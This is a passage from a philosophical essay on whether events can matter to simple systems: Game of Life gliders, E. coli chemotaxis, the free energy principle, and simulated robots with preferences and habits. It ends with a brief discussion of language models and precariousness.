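Gaul objects more generally that if a system's limits follow from everything it can do, they already reflect the effects of any regulation. The system therefore cannot change its course relative to them, and an adaptive system is on an adaptive course from the start. An observer can say that the system regulates itself only by dividing it into a regulator and the rest.

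This seems too strong. The temperature of a heated room also follows from everything in the room, including the thermostat. But the thermostat still regulates the temperature, because without it the room would get too hot or too cold. An observer may decide to consider the thermostat separately, but her decision doesn't change what happens when somebody disconnects it.

### Does survival matter to the glider?

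The rules and the glider's network determine which surroundings preserve it and which destroy it, so its survival is relative to the system. Beer calls these surroundings "good" and "bad" for the glider, and the quotation marks are his.

The glider does nothing to improve its chances of survival, however. A glider heading for open space and one heading for a cluster of on cells go through the same shapes until the cluster is close enough to affect the second glider. Some encounters reverse a glider away from danger and others send it towards danger, but nothing in its network makes the first outcome more likely.

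Beer argues that an encounter the glider survives can still change which later events it will survive. For example, the glider survives more than three times as many immediate surroundings in its wedge form as in its rocket form. An undisturbed glider nevertheless alternates between the two forms at every step, even though the wedge is safer.

Gaul suggests that a blue perturbation is meaningful to the glider simply as a blue perturbation, because of its place among all the changes the glider can undergo. The meaning need not be one that people would recognise. But if this is enough for meaning, it is hard to see why survival should be necessary, since a coin-sorting machine also has a definite set of responses. And if survival is necessary, events matter to the glider only in a very thin sense, because some of them end it but it never acts to prevent them.

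### Who picks out the glider?

All these results assume that the glider is an individual. The Game of Life's rules apply only to cells and their neighbours, so someone might object that the glider exists only because people notice its shape.

Closure partly answers this objection. Di Paolo and Thompson point out that an observer doesn't choose whether the processes she studies form a closed network. The glider's processes form such a network, but those in most groups of five cells don't.

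Beer and colleagues choose to count a glider as gone if anything disrupts its organisation, even for a moment. They acknowledge that the boundary of the viability region would be different if they allowed the glider to re-form immediately after a disruption.

Closure can also leave more than one candidate for the individual. A glider alone in an empty grid goes through four of the 16 configurations, and the processes in those four already form a closed network. As Gaul notes, an observer cannot learn all the interactions a glider is capable of by watching one undisturbed glider, and so has to add further considerations, such as symmetry. Someone who took the smaller network as the individual could say that a glider that turns round has perished and been replaced by another. On this view, green, brown and orange encounters would all be fatal.

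The two observers disagree about what counts as the same glider, as people might disagree about whether a caterpillar and the moth it becomes are the same animal. But they agree on which immediate surroundings leave no glider of any kind. These make up more than 99 per cent of all immediate surroundings, and which ones they are does not depend on either observer.

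## A bacterium in a sugar gradient and the enactive account of sense-making

The glider never acts to prevent its own destruction, but the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* tends to keep itself alive by swimming towards many of the sugars and amino acids it lives on and away from some poisons. Biologists call this chemotaxis and can trace it in *E. coli* almost molecule by molecule. Enactivists use it as their standard example of something mattering to an organism.

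### Runs, tumbles and a short memory

*E. coli* swims by rotating several flagella, long filaments driven by small motors in the cell's surface. When the motors turn anticlockwise, the filaments bundle together and drive the cell forward in a fairly straight line, which biologists call a run. When motors turn clockwise, the filaments separate and the cell tumbles, then sets off in a more or less random direction. The cell can't steer towards sugar, but it tumbles less often while the sugar concentration is rising. Its runs up the gradient therefore last longer than its runs down, and over many runs it drifts towards the source.

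To move up a sugar gradient, the bacterium has to compare the present concentration with the concentration a few seconds ago. Its receptors span the membrane, and on the inside they control an enzyme, CheA, whose activity makes the flagellar motors more likely to turn clockwise.

1. When sugar binds to the receptors, CheA becomes less active within a fraction of a second, so the cell tumbles less.
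2. Another enzyme then adds small chemical tags, methyl groups, to the receptors. The tags make CheA more active, and they accumulate until its activity has returned to its usual level.
3. When the sugar concentration falls, CheA becomes more active than usual and the cell tumbles more, until a further enzyme has removed enough tags to restore the usual level.

Binding changes quickly and methylation slowly, so the tags act as a record of the recent past, and CheA's activity reflects the difference between that record and the present. If a is CheA's activity, a* its usual level and m the amount of methylation, then roughly

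dm/dt = k(a* − a),

where k is a small constant. Methylation stops changing only when a = a*. This is true at almost any steady concentration, so a cell in a rich solution ends up tumbling about as often as a cell in a poor one. The activity that CheA keeps returning to is the same in plenty and in scarcity. This is awkward for the idea that stable states determine what matters, because the cell's swimming depends on temporary departures from the stable state. (The methylation level does settle at a different value for each concentration, but the cell swims the same way whatever that value is.)

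### Sugar and food

Varela (1997), in *Patterns of Life*, pointed out that biologists analyse how sucrose affects a swimming bacterium's membrane and how its flagella beat against the liquid, but also say that the bacterium is feeding. If someone removed the bacterium, the sugar and water would be chemically the same, but nothing in the dish would be food. Varela therefore distinguished an organism's environment, as a physicist might describe it, from its world, meaning its surroundings as they matter to the organism. He called the difference a "surplus of signification".

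The philosopher Evan Thompson, quoted in Villalobos and Ward's *Living Systems* (2015), makes much the same point about sucrose. The molecule exists whether or not anything eats it, but it is a nutrient only in relation to a metabolism. For example, some strains of *E. coli* grow on sucrose, while K-12, a common laboratory strain, cannot use it.

This is hard to deny, but it is also true of petrol, which is fuel only in relation to an engine. Varela further claims that the organism brings the relation about, because it continually produces the system that needs the sugar. When its self-production falters, for example because a nutrient runs short or the membrane tears, the cell acts on what is missing. A car, by contrast, stays intact when its tank is empty. Enactivists call the cell's activity sense-making, in which a system evaluates and regulates its encounters by what they mean for its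 own continuation.

### Better and worse

Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, concluded that self-production (autopoiesis) could not support this account alone, because it gives only an all-or-nothing norm, survive or perish. A well-fed bacterium produces itself, and so does one that will starve in an hour. By that norm, the two are doing equally well until the starving one dies.

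Let d be a system's distance from the limits of its viability. Self-production depends only on whether d is above zero. For some conditions to be better than others for a living system, it must also matter whether d is growing or shrinking. An observer could work out the direction of change for any system, including a glider. Di Paolo proposes that this direction matters to the system itself only if the system does something about it.

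He defines adaptivity as a system's capacity to regulate its own states and its relation to its surroundings. When an adaptive system gets close enough to the limits of what it can survive, it responds differently to tendencies that would take it past them and tendencies that would return it to safety. It turns the first kind into the second, or at least brings them closer to it. Adaptivity is more than robustness. A bacterial spore survives heat that would kill a growing cell because it is tough, but it doesn't change what it does as the danger increases. Two bacteria swimming in opposite directions along a sugar gradient may both be in no immediate danger, yet one is heading for hunger. An adaptive cell responds differently to these two paths before either becomes fatal.

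*E. coli* meets this definition only if we read it loosely. Its receptors respond to the sugar outside the cell, so a cell that already has plenty of food may keep moving up the gradient. But a rising sugar concentration is usually good for a bacterium, and the definition would exclude nearly every organism if it required them to measure directly how close they are to death.

The philosopher Nathaniel Barrett objects that enactivists speak of value in rich terms but explicitly define only a negative norm. The objection seems fair for a cell far from its limits. The norm "don't starve" explains why some sugar is better than none, but not why a well-fed cell would be better off with more.

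### Attractants that do not feed the cell

In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler published experiments that separate what attracts *E. coli* from what feeds it. His method was to put a fine glass tube containing a test chemical into a suspension of bacteria, and later to count how many had swum inside. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, list his main findings:

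- Some chemicals that the bacteria metabolise extensively do not attract them.
- Some chemicals that they cannot metabolise do attract them.
- A chemical still attracts them when another that they can metabolise is present.
- Chemicals with similar structures compete with each other as attractants, but not with chemicals of unrelated structure.
- Some mutants no longer swim towards certain attractants but can still metabolise them.

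Competition between similar chemicals suggests that they bind to the same receptors, and some mutants lose their attraction to a food but can still use it. Adler concluded that extensive metabolism of a chemical is neither necessary nor sufficient for attraction. Bacteria swim towards some useless chemicals that resemble sugars, such as D-fucose, which is similar to galactose. An account of significance has to address this attraction.

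It seems better to define what is significant for a cell by its metabolism than by what it swims towards. Galactose then matters to the cell as food and fucose doesn't, even though the cell swims towards both. This explains why approaching fucose is a waste of effort, and why a food can matter to a mutant that has lost the ability to find it. If whatever a cell swims towards were significant for it, fucose would be as significant as galactose, and significance would have little to do with the cell's continuation.

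But this answer creates a problem for the enactive account, which treats sense-making as the cell's own evaluation of what it meets. In Adler's bacteria, the receptors do the evaluating by responding to a molecule's shape, but the metabolism sets the standard by determining whether the molecule is useful. The two usually agree because bacteria whose receptors led them to food left more descendants. Di Paolo's definition doesn't mention this history, whereas teleosemantic theories start from it.

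### A simulated cell that its metabolism steers

Adler's findings do not hold for every bacterium. According to Gladys Alexandre and Igor Zhulin, the soil bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense* ignores chemicals that resemble its foods but that it can't use. If researchers block its metabolism of one attractant, it stops swimming towards that attractant but still swims towards others. If it already has another usable chemical, none of the attractants they studied draws it. Even in *E. coli* the evidence is mixed. Adler gave glycerol as an example of a food that doesn't attract the cell, but Zhulin and colleagues later observed the cells swimming towards glycerol at similar concentrations.

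Egbert and colleagues built a computer model to find out how much chemotaxis a metabolism could produce without receptors. Each simulated bacterium contains a catalyst that turns a raw material and a source of energy into more of the same catalyst. The catalyst decays, so its concentration falls when resources run short. The cell's probability of tumbling is proportional to that concentration. A cell with plenty of resources therefore tumbles so often that it stays where it is, while one that is short of them wanders until it reaches a place with more. Egbert and colleagues call this selective stopping.

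They started 100 of these bacteria on an even grid in a square 200 units wide and varied what the square contained:

| What the square contained | What the simulated bacteria did |
|---|---|
| One patch of both resources | gathered at the patch |
| The same patch, with a different pair of usable resources spread evenly everywhere | mostly stayed where they were |
| Two patches with different resources, then a chemical that blocked the use of one pair | left the blocked patch but stayed at the other |
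| Evenly spread resources, then a patch of toxin | moved away from the toxin |
| One resource in a strip on the left and its partner on the right | gathered on the right only after picking up the first resource |
| Two resources increasing in different directions, with a patch of toxin | gathered where the combination suited their metabolism |

The first four results match observations of real bacteria. The fifth shows that the same chemical can attract one cell and leave another unaffected, depending on what each has already absorbed. In all six cases, the cells respond to a chemical only through its effect on their metabolism, so what they approach is largely what sustains them. The toxin result is especially relevant to the question of history because the simulated cells have no ancestors. They also have no receptor for the toxin, but they move away from it because it disrupts their metabolism.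 A real cell that worked this way could respond suitably to a poison that none of its ancestors had met.

In the model, though, metabolism determines only what is good for a cell. Whether the cell acts accordingly depends on how its metabolism is linked to its movement, and the programmers chose that link when they made the catalyst increase tumbling. If they had made it suppress tumbling instead, the same resources would have sustained the cells, but the cells would have run through rich areas and lingered in poor ones.

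Egbert and colleagues also grant that the catalyst need not produce more of itself. A simpler reaction would have given much of the same behaviour. So we can't infer from the behaviour alone that the system produces itself, let alone that anything matters to it.

The model also doesn't clearly satisfy Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity. Its cells respond to how much catalyst they have, which indicates how near they are to running down, but not to whether that amount is rising or falling. *E. coli*'s receptors do detect change, but in the sugar outside rather than in the cell's own state. Egbert and colleagues report that in a later model, adding one chemical was enough to turn selective stopping into gradient climbing, so the same system can respond to its own state and detect change.

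Real cells may use both receptors and metabolism to control their movement. Fumarate, a product of ordinary metabolism, acts directly on the flagellar motor and makes tumbling more likely, as the model's catalyst does. As of 2010, though, nobody had tested whether it guides cells to food in this way. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, compared simple versions of both kinds of control. A cell that responded only to its surroundings failed to prolong its survival in some situations, and a cell that responded only to its metabolism failed in others. A simple switch between the two was enough to combine them effectively.

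### Maturana's objection

Maturana drew a much more austere conclusion than Varela from their theory of autopoiesis. He held that every physical system, living or not, responds to outside events according to its own structure. When someone presses a button on a tape recorder, the recorder's construction determines what happens next, and the same is true of a bacterium that meets sugar. In his view, living systems undergo structural changes, and purpose and value belong to observers' descriptions of them. He even said that "the environment exists only for an observer".

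Villalobos and Ward defend this view against the enactivists, particularly Thompson. They argue that every system responds according to its own structure, so such self-determination cannot distinguish organisms from other systems. Thompson also appeals to the loop in which a bacterium's movements affect what it senses, which in turn affects its movements. They reply that a loop, like a circle, has no beginning, end or direction. An observer may say that the cell is directed towards the sugar, but the loop's dynamics give her no more reason to pick out the sugar than any other part of the loop.

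Enactivists may reply that a bacterium responds to some things and not others. Villalobos and Ward answer that this is true of almost everything. A candle flame depends on oxygen and not on argon, and the water in a mug takes up material from the tea leaves but not from the bag. If neither the loop nor the selectivity alone gives a system a purpose, enactivists have to explain why the two together should.

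The argument about the circle is weaker than it looks, because a causal loop can have a direction in the sense that matters here, and an observer can find that direction without choosing it. Suppose a toilet cistern springs a small leak. The float sinks and opens the valve wider, and water soon flows in fast enough to keep the level almost where it was. The causes run in a loop, and no event in it comes first. But a plumber can discover that the loop regulates the level and not the flow, because after the leak the flow has changed a great deal and the level hardly at all.

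The swimming loop is only part of the cell's organisation. Di Paolo and Thompson's procedure of stopping one process at a time also reveals a difference between the cell and its surroundings that doesn't depend on an observer. The cell's metabolism and membrane each stop if the other does, and both need sugar, but the sugar in the water would still be there if the cell died.

The candle comparison is harder to answer, since a flame arguably counts as autonomous too. But Villalobos and Ward explicitly leave adaptivity aside, and adaptivity is what the candle lacks. A flame draws in fresh air because the air it heats rises. When oxygen runs short in a closed jar, the flame shrinks, heats less air and so draws in less, which makes the shortage worse. When a bacterium swims into less sugar, it tumbles more often, so it is more likely to find a direction in which the sugar increases.

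This suggests an answer to their question of why two conditions should achieve together what neither achieves alone. A flame depends on oxygen but does nothing to correct a shortage. The cistern corrects a falling water level, but its existence doesn't depend on that level. In a bacterium, what the system corrects also affects whether it continues to exist. Maturana could still rightly say that this is one more arrangement of structural changes. But the arrangement is a fact about the bacterium, and if "sugar matters to the cell" means no more than this, the claim is system-relative and true. It doesn't follow that the cell wants sugar or has an aim in view. Villalobos and Ward leave open whether enactivists could justify how they describe organisms on other grounds.

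### Need as seen from inside

Some enactivists want to claim more, and they draw on phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience from the first-person point of view, for support. Bogotá (2024), in *Life, sense-making, and subjectivity*, separates two accounts of sense-making that enactivists had not distinguished. The operational account describes how an organism is organised and regulates itself. The phenomenological account adds that the organism has a concerned perspective, from which things are good or bad.

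The addition goes back to the philosopher Hans Jonas. He imagined a god who was a perfect mathematician but had no body. This god could follow every reaction in a cell and would see matter passing through a stable pattern, but according to Jonas it would miss that the cell needs this matter. The cell's form outlasts any particular molecule, yet the cell dies if the exchange of molecules stops, so Jonas describes it as concerned for itself. He writes that "life can only be known by life", meaning that people can recognise the cell's need because they are alive and know need from inside.

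Weber and Varela adopted this argument in 2002 and attributed a form of subjectivity to all organisms. Later enactivists often dropped subjectivity and kept the operational account. Bogotá argues that without the phenomenological part, sense-making hardly differs from the contentless responsiveness that Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin attribute to simple minds, and natural selection could explain it. He concludes that the operational account is important but not enough to justify calling sense-making cognition, and that enactivists have to regard organisms as subjects in the broadest sense.

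Critics such as Villalobos and Ward call this anthropomorphism. Bogotá himself points out that enactivists usually infer a cell's concerns from its organisation, and its perspective from those concerns, even though having a concern already presupposes a perspective. Thompson denied in 2007 that sense-making implies sentience. He has since become more open to the idea that all life is sentient, but still finds no conclusive reason to believe it.

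Jonas's argument may explain how people come to see need in other organisms, but it doesn't show that they are right. People readily see intentions in cartoon triangles chasing each other, too. The mathematician god could calculate that the cell would fall apart without sugar and that it changes course when sugar declines. If this is what "need" means, the god has missed nothing. If "need" also includes a feeling, we need evidence that the cell has one, and our own familiarity with hunger isn't evidence about bacteria. So Bogotá is probably right that the operational account doesn't establish that a bacterium has a mind, but the account can still establish that sugar matters to the bacterium's continued existence and that the bacterium acts on this.

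### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed what some take to be a mathematical version of the same account. A living thing stays within a limited range of states. A human body, for example, is very unlikely to have a temperature of 45 °C. Friston's free energy principle measures how improbable a state s is by its surprisal, −ln p(s), and holds that a system that keeps its integrity must keep its surprisal low. Surprisal is usually too hard to calculate, so the theory uses a quantity that is never smaller than it, the free energy F:

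F ≥ −ln p(s).

A system that reduces F behaves as if it had a probabilistic model of its surroundings and either revised the model or changed the surroundings to make the two fit. In the theory, a Markov blanket separates the system from its surroundings. The blanket is a set of variables through which all influence between inside and outside passes, and the inside and outside are statistically independent given those variables.

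Several researchers have claimed that the free energy principle includes autopoiesis and the enactive approach, or even replaces them. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer reject this claim in *Laying down a forking path* (2022). They argue that a system can persist and organise itself without producing itself. A crystal growing in a solution persists and organises itself, but it doesn't keep regenerating the processes that formed it. Friston's mathematics also assumes a Markov blanket, whereas a cell has to make its membrane.

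They also deny that a Markov blanket is another name for operational closure. Outside influences can reach the processes of a closed network directly. Radiation passes through a cell's membrane unregulated, and a virus may get in, yet the network can survive both. The membrane is also part of the closed network, not a border around it.

Di Paolo and colleagues object mainly to how the principle treats history. In its most common form, the principle assumes that a system approaches a steady state, in which its condition may still vary but the probability of each condition stays the same. This pattern of variation eventually no longer depends on how the system got there. Di Paolo and colleagues hold that sense-making changes the pattern itself. When an infant goes from crawling to walking, her body and her relation to the floor change in ways that call for new variables and new laws. They conclude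 that the two theories are incompatible as they stand, though they don't claim to have proved that no future version could reconcile them.

Bogotá, in *Where There is Life There is Mind… And Free Energy Minimisation?*, replies that these critics have mistaken one version of the free energy principle for the whole. A newer version assigns probabilities to paths through the space of states instead of the states, and it doesn't assume a steady state. He thinks it can therefore model adaptive behaviour. He treats the principle as a way of modelling organisms and leaves it to others to define life and mind.

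This answers the objection to steady states, but it doesn't obviously cover the infant, since a path still runs through a space whose variables someone has listed. Accepting it also means conceding much of what Di Paolo and colleagues want. The principle applies to a great many systems, including, in one example from the literature, two pendulum clocks that fall into step, and hardly anyone thinks that staying in step matters to the clocks. Improbable conditions can also be good. For a bacterium that has spent most of its life close to starvation, a rich patch of sugar may be very improbable, but it is still good for the cell. A modeller can allow for this by giving the simulated cell a preference for sugar, but she must then justify that preference, and the obvious place to look for a justification is the cell's metabolism.

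## Simulated robots whose preferences and habits sustain themselves

Someone who always sits in the same chair at the kitchen table may not like finding a guest in it. Another chair would meet her bodily needs just as well, so those needs don't explain why she minds. Some enactivists think that a pattern of behaviour that keeps itself going, much as a cell does, can make events matter. Events could then matter even to a robot, which has no metabolism. Two simulated robots, one with a preference and one with habits, help test this idea.

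### A robot with two lights to choose from

In *Toward Spinozist Robotics*, Iizuka and Di Paolo (2007) define a preference as the strength with which an agent sticks to a choice when circumstances change. How often the agent makes the choice matters less, since someone may take the bus every day only because no train runs.

In the simplest model of a preference, each option is an attractor. Iizuka and Di Paolo reject this model because the system would stay in one attractor forever without noise, and with noise it would switch whenever a random disturbance was large enough. Neither is much like the way a person gradually loses a taste for coffee. They wanted a system whose own activity reshapes its attractors.

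Their robot is a disc with two wheels on an unlimited plane, and it has separate sensors for two kinds of light, A and B. Ten simulated neurons control it. Four receive signals from the sensors, two drive the wheels and four are internal. The activation y(i) of neuron i follows

τ(i) × dy(i)/dt = −y(i) + Σ w(j,i) × z(j) + I(i).

Here τ(i) determines how slowly the neuron responds, w(j,i) is the weight of the connection from neuron j, and I(i) is any input from the sensors. The firing rate z(j) lies between 0 and 1 and rises with neuron j's activation.

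The weights also change while the robot moves, an idea taken from Ashby's homeostat. For the connection from neuron i to neuron j,

dw(i,j)/dt = η(i,j) × z(i) × p(z(j)),

where η(i,j) is a learning rate and p depends on the firing rate of the receiving neuron. For an internal neuron, p is zero if that rate is between 0.15 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.85. At any other rate, p has whichever sign moves the rate back towards the nearer range. The weights into a neuron therefore stay the same while it fires within either range and start to change when it leaves.

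Iizuka and Di Paolo matched one of each internal neuron's ranges to each light. The upper range corresponded to light A in half of the neurons and to light B in the other half. Over many generations, an evolutionary algorithm selected robots that approached the correct light while keeping their neurons within that light's ranges. When both lights were present, the correct one shone steadily and the other blinked.

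After evolution, the researchers removed the blinking. They showed one successful robot 100 successive pairs of steady lights, so nothing outside the robot indicated which light to approach. The robot kept going to the same kind of light for long periods and switched kinds only four times.

The researchers measured the robot's preference at a given moment by saving the state of its neurons and body and restarting it from there many times, with the lights at different angles each time. When restarted from its state at the 20th pair, the robot went to B almost wherever the lights were. From its state at the 50th, it nearly always went to A. From its states at the 25th and 95th, its choice depended on the positions of the lights, so its preference was weak at those points.

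In the 50th trial, they also swapped the two lights while the robot was on its way to A. If they did this early on, the robot turned and went to A in its new place. If they waited until about step 350 of the 750-step journey, the signal from B was so strong after the swap that the robot stayed with B.

In another test, the researchers removed A. The robot then usually failed to approach B, although B was the only light left and evolution had favoured robots that approach a single light. The signal from B was strong enough to follow. When the researchers instead moved A to B's position and removed B, the robot received light of the same intensity from the same spot and found A.

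Infants between about 7 and 12 months old do something similar when they look for a toy where they found it before rather than where they just saw someone hide it. Iizuka and Di Paolo report that a model with the same kind of controller reproduces both this error and its disappearance with age, so the persistence may not require a belief about where the toy is.

### Where the preference lies

The same kind of light attracts the robot at the 20th pair of lights and has little effect on it at the 50th, so the stimulus alone doesn't determine the preference. The controller alone doesn't determine it either, because how often the robot switches preference depends on how the lights are presented. The robot switched 1.16 times per 100 pairs on average when each new pair appeared at random positions, and 0.25 times when every pair appeared in the same position relative to the robot. When both lights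 stayed where they were for an equally long time, the average was 0.039, or about 39 switches in 1,000 runs.

The robot could thus switch preferences when nothing outside it had changed, but it switched much more often in varied surroundings. Even with fixed lights, its own movements change what its sensors receive, so the controller never runs in isolation. Switching also seems to depend on the changing weights. When the researchers froze the weights at the 20th or 50th pair, the robot kept its current preference for the rest of the test.

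Iizuka and Di Paolo describe the robot's preference as a constraint on behaviour that behaviour in turn shapes, and conclude that it isn't located anywhere in the controller. They think it is a mistake to ask whether a particular choice was spontaneous or came from outside, because the robot and its environment always both contribute. One can ask instead how easily a change in the environment would have altered the choice.

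This is convincing about how the preference arises and how long it lasts. But their way of measuring it suggests that, at a given moment, a strong preference is a fact about the robot, much as a suntan is a feature of the skin even though sunlight helped produce it. When they restart the robot from a saved state and move the lights around, it goes to A almost every time.

Nothing so far makes reaching A better for the robot than reaching B or going nowhere. Drawing on Spinoza's doctrine that each thing strives to persevere in its being, Iizuka and Di Paolo speak of "tension" when a system's state leads it to reorganise and "satisfaction" when its organisation stays the same. But when the robot's neurons leave their ranges, only some weights change, and the robot doesn't break down or run short of anything. Iizuka and Di Paolo grant that imposing the ranges arbitrarily severely limits the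 robot's autonomy, and that their model leaves out any capacity to appreciate the value of a choice. They suggest that a more autonomous robot would produce such stable regions through its own activity.

### Habits that wear a path

*Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior* (Egbert and Barandiaran, 2014) describes a model that sets no ranges and gives no reward for any behaviour. Repeating a behaviour makes it more likely to recur, much as people walking across a field wear a path that attracts more walkers.

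The current values of a robot's sensors and motors make up its sensorimotor state, x. As the robot moves, its controller stores records called nodes. Each node contains a past state p, the velocity v at which the state was changing at the time, and a weight w. The weight changes according to

dw/dt = −1 + 10 × d(p,x), where d(p,x) = 2 / (1 + exp(1000 × |p − x|²)).

The closeness d is 1 when the robot is exactly in the recorded state and almost 0 when it is far from that state. A node therefore gains up to nine units of weight per unit of time while the robot is near the state and loses about one unit while the robot is far from it. The node keeps its weight only if the robot spends at least a tenth of its time near the state.

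The motor values μ then change at a rate that averages over the nodes:

dμ/dt = Σ ω(w) × d(p,x) × (v + a) / Σ ω(w) × d(p,x).

Only the motor components of v and a are used. The term v makes the motors change as they did when the robot was in a similar state before, and a pulls the robot towards familiar states. The function ω(w) = 2 / (1 + exp(−0.0025w)) converts a node's weight w into its influence, which is 1 for a new node and approaches 2 if the robot keeps returning to it. If the robot stays away, the influence falls to about 0.15 after 1,000 units of time.

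In the simplest experiment, the robot could only move back and forth along a line with a light at one point. For 20 units of time, a fixed program made it oscillate on one side of the light. When the nodes took over, it kept oscillating at about the same distance from the light, with about the same frequency and amplitude. The researchers later put it back at its starting point, and it soon resumed oscillating.

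A simulated robot with two wheels and two light sensors was trained to approach a light directly, approach it with a wiggle, or avoid it. Each behaviour lasted long after the nodes from training would have faded without reinforcement, because it kept returning the robot to the states those nodes recorded, which reinforced them.

In a further experiment, the robot had no training. The researchers filled its controller with 5,000 nodes from random walks and started it from many random positions. They sorted its behavior by eye into five repeating patterns, one of which was a rounded square around the light. All five patterns kept this robot close to the light, but some other robots with random nodes developed habits that kept them away from it.

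Not all of these habits are attractors. In one case, a robot turned in tight loops that sustained themselves for a while, but each loop brought it slightly closer to the light, until it reached states where other nodes took control. Someone who looked only for attractors would miss a habit like this.

Egbert and Barandiaran disturbed their robots only by moving them and, in the later experiments, resetting their motors. They expect that a moving light, no light or a body with inertia would change which habits can last, but they didn't test this.

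They compare habits to living things because both disappear if the activity that sustains them stops. Their equations support this only in part. Because the motors follow an average of the nodes, a faded node loses influence only to stronger nodes nearby. If someone switched the robot off while all its nodes kept fading, the strongest nodes would dominate at least as much as before when it restarted. A habit in this model therefore seems to last, even when unused, until another replaces it.

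### Can a habit supply its own norms?

Xabier Barandiaran, the philosopher who co-wrote the habit model, wants to derive norms from such patterns. He doubts that all norms of behaviour can come from biology. Backgammon, for example, has good and bad moves, even though playing it well does little for anyone's survival.

He proposes that habits can form a closed network, in which carrying out each habit helps keep the others going. For example, a runner who goes to bed early finds it easier to get up to run, and running makes her sleepy in time for another early night. An event is good for such a network if it helps the network continue and bad if it threatens the network. A late party is bad for the runner's routine, whatever it does to her health. Events could matter to a robot in the same way. Unlike Varela's ring, a robot can also act, and so help bring about the conditions its habits need.

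But habits can harm whoever has them, as Egbert and Barandiaran point out. If the local shop runs out of cigarettes, this threatens a smoker's habit but is good for her lungs. The proposal can allow for this, since an event can be good for one thing and bad for another. However, so far it explains only how events matter to the habit, not whether they matter to the smoker or the robot.

Barandiaran can answer that the agent is the whole network of habits, so a habit that crowds out the others is bad for the agent. This works for a smoker who has to give up running because of her smoking. It works less well for someone whose habits all revolve around a drug and support one another. Her network may sustain itself very well, and we can call it bad only by appealing to her body or to what she thinks of her life.

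The simulated robot is not a test of this answer, because Egbert and Barandiaran don't show that any of its five patterns depends on the others. They leave open whether a single habit is enough for agency or a self-regulating network is needed.

The modellers wrote a reinforcement rule that makes repetition likely, so a sceptic may also object that the habits last because the modellers wanted them to. But the rule doesn't mention lights or squares, and which patterns last depends on the robot's body, its surroundings and what it has done before. Dogs didn't choose the rules by which their nerve connections change either, and we still regard their habits as their own. A more important difference between the robot and a dog is that the program keeps adding and strengthening nodes whatever the robot does, whereas a dog loses its capacity to form habits if one of them kills it.

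A rut in a road is a harder case because it also reinforces itself. Wheels deepen the rut, and the rut guides more wheels into it. Egbert and Barandiaran themselves compare their model to trails and to a river that shapes its own drainage basin. If self-reinforcement were enough for events to matter to a system, a new layer of gravel would matter to the rut.

Di Paolo and Thompson's procedure for finding closure shows how the robot differs from the rut. If someone fills in the rut, carts still use the road because farmers have to get to market, so the traffic doesn't depend on the rut. But if someone deletes the robot's nodes, it stops tracing its rounded square, and if it does something else in those states for long enough, new nodes override the old ones. The nodes and the behaviour depend on each other, though the nodes depend on the behaviour less than the comparison with living things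 suggests.

A candle flame is closed too, so enactivists also require adaptivity. To be adaptive, a habit would have to respond differently when it is about to lapse, as when a runner notices that she has missed two mornings and sets an alarm. The model has a little of this, because the term a pulls the robot back towards familiar states. However, the sides of a rut also push a straying wheel back, and neither the rut nor the robot responds to the pattern as a whole dying out.

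### Whose goals does a robot have?

Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, argue that a robot's goals remain its designer's as long as its existence doesn't depend on what it does. They start with the thermostat, whose "goal" comes from its designer, and argue that extra complexity doesn't change this. A designer can give a robot two more inputs and label them "hunger" and "thirst", but they are two more numbers that affect its movements, and only the labels connect them with needs.

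Froese and Ziemke also discuss an imaginary robot that has to keep moving on a table without falling off. The theorists Bourgine and Stewart were willing to call such a robot cognitive, because what it senses triggers actions that satisfy a constraint on its viability. Froese and Ziemke then add an arbitrary constraint that the robot must stay on one side of the table. It now fails if it crosses the middle, but failing makes no difference to the robot. The constraint is observer-relative, since the experimenter can add or drop it at will.

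An organism's constraints differ from a robot's because an organism exists only as long as it keeps rebuilding itself, while a robot with a flat battery is still the same robot. Froese and Ziemke, drawing on Jonas, call the organism's way of existing "being by doing". They conclude that nothing can have meaning for a system unless the system is adaptive and produces its own identity under precarious conditions, though they don't claim that these two properties are sufficient.

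The robot with two lights fails this requirement, and so does the body of the robot with habits, which remains intact in the simulation whatever the robot does. The habits are a less clear case, because a habit exists only as something the robot keeps doing. Froese and Ziemke leave open whether metabolism is the only way to exist like this. Their first design principle requires a system to generate its own identity "at some level of description", which could be the level of habits, so their argument doesn't rule out Barandiaran's proposal.

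The step from precariousness to having goals of one's own is harder to defend. Froese and Ziemke concede that it isn't logically necessary and ask readers to judge it by the coherence of the theory it supports. Suppose an engineer builds a robot whose casing crumbles unless it keeps finding sealant. The robot is precarious, but the engineer chose the casing and the need for sealant. If the robot also had to rebuild its motors and controller from materials it found, the engineer's choices would seem less important. Similarly, farmers have shaped sheep by breeding them for thousands of years, but grass still matters to sheep because of how they live now.

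In *Strange (mental) machines*, Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands raise a difficulty that applies to both robots and bacteria. An adaptive system must evaluate how it is doing. If each evaluation gets its meaning from a further one, the series never ends. They ask whether we can still speak of a mind if a blind mechanism can do the evaluating. An enactivist who claims only that events matter to the system can accept the blind mechanism. The receptors and methyl tags of *E. coli* are such a mechanism, and sugar still keeps the cell alive. The difficulty remains for enactivists who also want a subject with a point of view.

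Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, also fail Froese and Ziemke's requirement. A model's stored weights persist whether or not it is used, and its developers choose what its training rewards. The text it produces can contain something more like a habit. A model that has repeated a phrase several times may get stuck on it, because each repetition makes the next more likely. This loop lasts only as long as the model keeps producing it, but nothing happens to the model when it ends. Other researchers would reject the requirement itself. Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues describe a recent tendency to treat cognitive processes as mechanisms that nonliving systems could have as well as organisms. On that view, a language model might have some of these processes even though it isn't precarious. This may be right about cognition, but it doesn't show that anything matters to the model,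 since a chess program can find the winning move even though winning doesn't matter to it.

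## The frog, the fly and the claim that content comes from selection

A hungry frog will snap at a lead pellet flicked past it, just as it snaps at a fly. Most people would say it has made a mistake. If they are right, some state of the frog has content, because that state presents the pellet as something it isn't. The question of whether there is a mistake also arises when a bacterium swims towards a useless sugar, but philosophers have mainly used the frog as their example.

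### What the frog's eye responds to

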